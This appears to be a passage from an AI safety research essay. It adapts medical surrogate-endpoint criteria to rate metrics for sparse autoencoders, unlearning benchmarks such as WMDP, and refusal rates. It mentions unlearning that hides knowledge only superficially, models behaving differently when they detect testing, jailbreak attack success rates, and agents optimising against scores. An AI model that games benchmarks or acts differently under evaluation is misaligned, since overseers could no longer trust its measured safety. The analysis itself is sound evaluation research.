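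The statistician Ross Prentice had published criteria in 1989 for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the whole effect of the treatment. *Informed decision-making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, gives the second condition formally. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, then

risk of T given S and Z = risk of T given S

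Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurements, learning which treatment the patient had shouldn't change the estimated risk. This is a much stronger requirement than correlation. Arrhythmia predicted death well in untreated patients, but the drugs also affected survival in some other way.

The same condition applies to unlearning, where S is WMDP accuracy, Z is the unlearning method, and T is the presence of hazardous knowledge. If accuracy were a valid surrogate, two models with equally low scores would have equally little hazardous knowledge, whichever methods were used. O'Brien and colleagues showed that they don't. Circuit breaking and data filtering both produced low scores, but training on unrelated text undid only the circuit breaking. Anyone estimating how much hazardous knowledge a model retains would therefore want to know the method as well as the score.

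Prentice's condition is too strict to use as a pass mark. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria important as concepts but of limited practical use. A scorer can instead use them to ask whether candidates with the same score but different methods behave the same on a better test.

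A proxy metric can be valid for one kind of intervention and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%, so cholesterol was a misleading surrogate for these treatments as a group. It was a good surrogate for simvastatin, which lowered cholesterol by 25% and overall mortality by 30% in a later trial. A scorer should therefore rate a metric's validity again whenever researchers introduce a new kind of method.

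Fleming and DeMets still recommend surrogates for early trials that screen for promising treatments. For the definitive trial, they recommend measuring the real outcome, except in rare cases where researchers have rigorously validated the surrogate. A scorer can likewise use easy-to-compute metrics for screening and better tests for final claims.

The precedent is limited because CAST could settle the question by counting deaths, and researchers have no safe equivalent for the most serious alignment claims. Human hearts also change little from one decade to the next, but developers replace their models every few months, so evidence that a metric was valid for last year's models may no longer apply. Unlike a patient's heart, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it's being tested.

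Alignment researchers have one advantage over doctors. They can apply two methods to identical copies of a model and repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows.

People can also overreact to a result like CAST's. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Raters could make the same mistake with proxies. An SAE score that fails to predict steering may still predict something else, and the failure of one refusal metric isn't evidence against all of them.

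### Ratings for the three agendas

The ratings below apply the procedure to metrics from all three agendas. They assume little selection, meaning each result was chosen from about ten attempts or fewer. The validity figures are judgements, and another scorer could reasonably differ by 0.1 or 0.2.

| Metric | Claim or decision | Reliability | Validity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction fidelity | The latents match the model's concepts | 0.95–1.0 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.10–0.30 |
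| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | Ranking SAEs trained in the usual way | 0.8–0.95 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.24–0.57 |
| Low WMDP accuracy | Unlearning has removed the knowledge | 0.95–1.0 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.05–0.20 |
| Low WMDP accuracy | Data filtering kept the knowledge out | 0.95–1.0 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Retraining on some facts and testing on others | Unlearning has removed the knowledge | 0.7–0.9 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.42–0.72 |
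| Attack success rate by phrase search | The model gives little harmful help | 0.95–1.0 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.10 |
| Attack success rate by rubric | The model gives little harmful help | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.30–0.63 |
| Refusal rate on unambiguous requests for help with mass violence, from whole responses | The model doesn't assist with such requests | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | An agent will stay within its authorised scope | 0.8–0.95 | 0–0.2 | 0–0.19 |

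Reconstruction fidelity gets a low validity rating because SAEs with the same score had recovered very different shares of the known features. The rating is above zero because fidelity does help identify poor SAEs. Sparse probing gets a higher rating, but for a more modest purpose. It would rate much lower as evidence that a single SAE had learned something, since a random SAE achieves most of the same score.

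WMDP accuracy appears twice, with very different ratings, because unlearning can lower the score by suppressing answers, while filtering the training data leaves the model with little knowledge to suppress. A single rating for the benchmark would therefore mislead. The rating for filtering is no higher than 0.8 because multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure skills that take several steps, and because some of the excluded material may have got past the filter.

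The split-fact test is less reliable than WMDP accuracy, since its result depends on how researchers split the facts and retrain the model, but it deserves far more credit. Deeb and Roger showed that a method can come close to passing the test and that the test detects knowledge they knew was present. However, it applies only to independent facts.

Among the refusal metrics, the phrase search is very consistent but close to useless. The rubric agreed well with human raters. Its reliability range is wide because language models can disagree about which answers are harmful, and its validity is at most 0.7 because a convincing answer may be wrong. For unambiguous requests about mass violence, refusal is nearly the same as the target property. The last row is low because GPT-6 Sol refused much more often but improved only modestly at respecting access warnings.

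Averaging the two ratings would give reconstruction fidelity about 0.53 to 0.65 and WMDP accuracy after unlearning about 0.50 to 0.60, so both would look respectable. The cap gives the validity rating in almost every row and barely changes the order of the metrics.

If AI agents will make hundreds of attempts to raise one of these scores, the figures in the table are too high. A scorer with no evidence about performance after optimisation should then use a figure no higher than the bottom of each range, and require an independent check of every winning method. The middle of the range seems fair if there are several benchmarks, a limit on over-refusal and an audit that agents can't see, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

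### Audited and unaudited metrics

One objection is that this procedure penalizes researchers for reporting their metrics' faults. Researchers have tested SAE metrics extensively and published the faults they found, while researchers on another agenda might report a metric that nobody has tested. If raters discount the untested metric less, researchers have a reason to avoid audits.

A scorer can give an untested metric a default validity rating based on how tested metrics have turned out. The validity ratings in the table average about 0.4, and those for the easily computed metrics range from nearly 0 to 0.8. A default range of 0.1 to 0.6 would be reasonable when the scorer knows nothing else about the metric. This range may be slightly too low, since researchers are more likely to audit metrics they already distrust and to publish audits that find problems.

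An untested metric can still score higher than one that has failed its tests, and it should, because the failed one is known to be poor. The scorer can make the incentive to avoid audits much weaker by using the bottom of each range for decisions that would be hard to reverse. An untested metric then gets 0.1, the same as reconstruction fidelity, and an audit that goes well could raise it to 0.4 or more. The scorer can also fund audits directly. Training an SAE with a frozen decoder, for example, costs no more than training an ordinary one.

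### Better tests that cost more

Another objection is that a scorer may be judging an agenda by its easiest metric to compute when the agenda has a much better test that is harder to run. Unlearning researchers don't have to rely on WMDP accuracy, and SAE researchers don't have to rely on reconstruction error.

A scorer should rate an agenda on the best test its researchers will run, with some allowance for the time and compute it takes. Evaluability depends on how easy a test is to run as well as how accurate it is, so a test that requires training a model from scratch should get less credit than an equally accurate one that takes an afternoon. A better test that exists only in principle should get no credit.

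Researchers can often get most of the benefit by using both. Suppose there are 100 candidate methods, a cheap metric that correlates with the target at 0.3, and an expensive test that correlates at 0.9. If both measures are normal and their errors are independent, the expected results are:

| How the winner is chosen | Expensive tests | Gain over an average candidate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
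| Cheap metric only | 0 | 0.75 |
| Expensive test on 10 random candidates | 10 | 1.4 |
| Cheap metric picks 10, expensive test picks the winner | 10 | 1.8 |
| Expensive test on all 100 | 100 | 2.3 |

Screening with the easy-to-compute metric gets about 80% of the full gain with a tenth as many runs of the better test. Even a metric with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore useful, provided the better test makes the final choice. The screen would do harm if degenerate candidates filled most of the ten places, so it makes sense to add a few candidates chosen at random.

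### Poor metrics in worthwhile agendas

The discount applies only to an agenda's evaluability. An agenda may be important and likely to succeed even if its usual metric is nearly meaningless. Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs but still calls them a powerful tool for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and no score in the table measures that usefulness. A scorer who treats a credit of 0.1 as the value of the whole agenda repeats the original mistake of confusing an easily computed number with the property of interest.

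An agenda's results can still be judged when its metric gets low credit. If Carlsmith is right about experimental work, competent reviewers can learn a lot by reading the experiments, and an agenda should never get less evaluability credit than that review alone would justify. The metric's credit does affect who should do the work. An agenda whose metric deserves a credit of 0.7 can reasonably go to AI agents with some human checks, whereas one at 0.1 needs people who can judge the research without the metric, and the scorer should budget for their time.

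The exception is a metric that makes reviewers' judgment worse. If reviewers see a WMDP score of 26% and stop asking whether the model still has the knowledge, they would have judged better without the score. Marks and his critic agree that such a metric is worse than none, and it makes sense to leave it out of the rating and ask for a recovery test instead.
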